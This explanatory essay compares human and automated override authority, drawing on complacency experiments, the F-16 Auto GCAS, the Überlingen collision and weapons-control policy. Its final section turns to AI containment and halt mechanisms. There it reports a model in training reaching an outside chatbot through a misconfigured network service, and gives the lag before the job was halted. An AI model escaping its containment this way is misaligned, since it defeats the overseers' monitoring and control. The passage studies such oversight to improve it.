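People do even worse when a machine usually handles the monitoring. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer and manage fuel in a simulated cockpit while a computer monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers had to step in when the computer missed one. They caught about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability alternated between high and low every ten minutes. In a second experiment, in which monitoring was the only task, people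 caught nearly all of the failures. The lapses were caused by the combination of workload and steady reliability, both of which are normal in a cockpit.

Automation bias also affects people who have the correct information in front of them. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flight task with gauges that were always right. Half also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, its users responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, they followed that advice about 65 percent of the time.

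Students may trust a computer more readily than professionals do, but training does not remove the effect. In an earlier simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), nearly all the airline pilots shut down a healthy engine after a false fire message that other indications did not support.

People need time to take over from an automated system even when they know they must. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a motorway simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds if they had been reading, and the slowest took more than 25 seconds. These drivers had received a plain request and had nothing to diagnose. The figures come from cars and do not transfer directly to cockpits, but they show why designers have to plan for slow responders as well as typical ones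 instead of assuming a single short response time.

Simulator practice is of limited help because, as Hawley points out, the extreme situations in which people most need their skill are the hardest to reproduce.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighters

The experiments support giving the machine more authority in some cases, and the best evidence for this comes from fighter aircraft. In controlled flight into terrain, a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious. The US Air Force lost 24 people in 34 such F-16 accidents between 1992 and 2004, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*.

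The Air Force first tried fitting the F-16 with six different warning systems, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change, an Air Force programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine. Unconscious pilots could not respond to the warnings, and other pilots got so many early warnings that they ignored them or switched the systems off.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses GPS and a digital terrain map to predict the aircraft's path. When only 1.5 seconds remain before recovery becomes impossible, it takes over the controls, rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot.

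The 1.5 seconds came from flight tests. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached the limit of their own comfort and rated their anxiety. Engineers used the results to find how late the system had to act to avoid annoying a pilot who was in control. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues), pilots said that the system did not pull up sooner than they would have.

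The designers also required the system to do no harm, not impede the pilot and avoid collisions, in that order of priority. They put avoiding collisions last, even though it was the system's purpose, and accepted that the system would fail to prevent some collisions so that it would rarely act without cause. Boeing's engineers could have used the same ranking for MCAS, since little harm resulted when MCAS failed to activate.

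The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. One of the pilots, a trainee in an Arizona squadron's international programme, had lost consciousness in flight. The laboratory's older *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* counts ten aircraft saved by July 2020, or about 1.7 a year. That rate is plausible compared with earlier losses of about 2.6 a year, because only some F-16s had the system. A conscious pilot might have recovered from some of the other dives without help, so the exact number is less certain than the general result.

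There is less evidence on false activations. In testing that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If each pull-up was an independent trial, the chance of failure is below about 0.2 percent with 95 percent confidence. But this result measures whether the manoeuvre works, and gives little indication of how often the system acts when it should not. The laboratory's tally counts only saves. The closest thing to a figure for service use is Lyons's remark in Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust* that the system "does not interfere very often". Operational pilots interviewed for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) generally trusted the system and tended to blame its faults on hardware.

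Pilots originally insisted on being able to override the system at any moment, but tests changed their minds. According to Mark Skoog, a NASA engineer quoted by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, an override of just 0.3 seconds during a hard pull-up made the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude. A disoriented pilot may push the wrong way, so a total override would let the pilot defeat the system in the emergency it exists for. Pilots can still turn it off during operations, so they can make that decision before they are in danger.

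Pilots can also trust the system too much. Lyons and his co-authors warn that such pilots may fly more aggressively and rely on it to rescue them. The system would then be preventing some accidents that it had made more likely.

### The Überlingen collision

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, that exchanges signals with other aircraft. If two aircraft are about to collide, it issues instructions for one crew to climb and the other to descend, but leaves the flying to the pilots.

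On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed their command. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the command to climb, but the crew kept following the controller, who repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended, and they collided 36 seconds after the TCAS commands, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft.

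The controller did not know about the TCAS commands to either crew. He was working alone while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled both the visual collision warning on his screen and his main telephone line. In its 2004 report, the German accident bureau named his late reaction and the Tupolev's descent against the TCAS command as the immediate causes. It also found that the rules on which instruction took priority were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the crew did not simply disobey a clear rule.

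The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed TCAS or both had followed only the controller. TCAS would have sent the Tupolev up and the Boeing down, while the controller's instructions would have kept the Boeing level as the Tupolev passed below. The danger arose because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. International rules now require pilots to follow a TCAS command even if a controller says otherwise.

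### Whether people should always have the last word

Auto GCAS and Überlingen are strong evidence that a person should not always be able to overrule the machine. In both, the machine had newer or better information and the person had only seconds to act. But a rule that always favours the machine is just as clearly wrong, because the captain of Lion Air flight 043 was right to cut off MCAS.

A better rule gives the final decision to whichever of the human or the automation has the more reliable information in the time available. The priorities also have to be set in advance and known to everyone, since a crew cannot work them out in half a minute. This rule is hard to apply because reliability varies. TCAS needs correct altitude data from both aircraft, and Auto GCAS needs an accurate map and position. A designer who removes the override has to show that faults in the system's data are rarer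 than human mistakes. Boeing had not shown this for MCAS when it bypassed the column cutout.

Defenders of human control also make an argument that does not depend on accident rates. They want a person to make any decision to kill someone with a machine, and to answer for it.

### Positions on human control of weapons

Paul Scharre, who helped to write Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that the danger depends on how much damage a weapon can do before people regain control. A person who authorises each attack can stop after the first mistake, whereas identical software may repeat the mistake across every weapon that runs it. This argument has a limit in the Patriot case, because human authorisation did not prevent the Tornado shootdown and the changes that followed did not prevent a second error.

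Hawley accepts that defending against large missile attacks requires automation, but says that using it prudently takes crews who have learned from experience when to trust the system, long practice with difficult cases, and tests of people and machine together early enough to change the design. He also criticises the existing requirement for "positive human control", saying that nobody has clearly defined it and that developers treat it as met by "a warm body" at the controls.

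After cataloguing 28 air defence systems, Bode and Watts argue that human control has often become meaningless, because the systems are too fast and complex for operators to make deliberate decisions and each new automated function has left people with less to decide. They think military practice has quietly made this reduced role seem normal. They want a treaty that requires operators to understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, to know the surrounding situation, and to be able to question the system's decisions. They consider training necessary but not sufficient.

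Their three requirements describe what the crew that shot down the Tornado lacked. But their detailed cases are all shootdowns of the wrong aircraft, so they show how human control of air defence fails but not how often it works. It worked, for example, when Alpha Battery decided to check the second Hornet's flight data.

The US Department of Defense allows autonomous weapons, but its Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts from this approval some supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against sudden or very heavy attacks, if they fire at objects such as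 missiles and not at people. The Army built Patriot's automatic mode for this kind of defense.

The exemption is reasonable for attacks too fast for an operator to handle, but supervision is also weakest in those attacks. The word "appropriate" has the same weakness as "positive human control" because it lets officials fit the rule to each weapon without committing them to any test of whether operators can catch a mistake. The directive does require realistic testing and training, and its value for crews like those of 2003 depends mostly on how demanding that testing and training are.

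### Actions that leave a safe state

How much human control an action needs also depends on what happens if the machine is wrong. Some automatic actions leave the system in a safe state, where nothing gets worse while people find out what happened, but others do harm at once.

| Automatic action | If triggered falsely | If it fails to happen when needed |
|---|---|---|
| New MCAS switches itself off | The column is too light in a few rare situations | A false reading could push the nose down |
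| Auto GCAS pulls up | A few seconds of lost control, usually at a safer height | The aircraft hits the ground |
| A plant shuts itself down | Lost production and a risky restart | A leak or explosion |
| Original MCAS lowers the nose | The aircraft heads towards the ground | The column is too light near a stall |
| Patriot fires | The interceptor may destroy a friendly aircraft | A missile may hit the people below |

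A simple rule follows from the costs. Let *F* be the harm from acting falsely and *M* the harm from failing to act. If *P* is the probability that the danger is real, acting does less expected harm when

*P* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false action, the machine should act whenever the probability of danger is above 1 percent. If the two are equally bad, it should act only above 50 percent. With the original MCAS, a false action could cause a crash, while a missed danger meant a light control column. The system should therefore have acted only when it was nearly certain of the danger, and a single angle-of-attack vane could never provide that certainty.

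Patriot is a harder case because both errors can kill. Firing can destroy a friendly aircraft, and holding fire is safe only if the track is not a missile. A missile aimed at empty desert justifies a different threshold for firing than one aimed at a crowded camp, but the crew may see the same symbol for both.

A state's safety can also change with time. An aircraft can fly for hours without MCAS, but pulling up would be dangerous if another aircraft were directly above.

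### Automatic halts of AI systems

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company contains and monitors its most advanced AI models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt it. Output also stops if the central system fails.

Those 35 seconds are only the last part of the time an override needs. On 20 September 2026, a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a misconfigured network service. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job was not stopped for about two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). As with Patriot, recognising a problem and deciding what to do can take much longer than using the control. OpenAI now halts a job automatically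 if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

Unlike a false alarm in MCAS or Patriot, wrongly halting a research job usually causes only a delay and some lost computing time, and staff can restart the job. *F* is therefore small, so an automatic halt on weak evidence makes sense where an automatic missile launch would not. Too many false halts could still lead staff to loosen the monitoring, just as F-16 pilots switched off their warnings.

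Stopping a system is much more disruptive if people depend on it. Halting a model that helps run a hospital or a power grid could do harm, so its operators would need a fallback that works without it, as the 737 MAX can fly without MCAS. Control Room covers research jobs, where this is seldom a concern. Halting a model also cannot recall anything it has already sent out.
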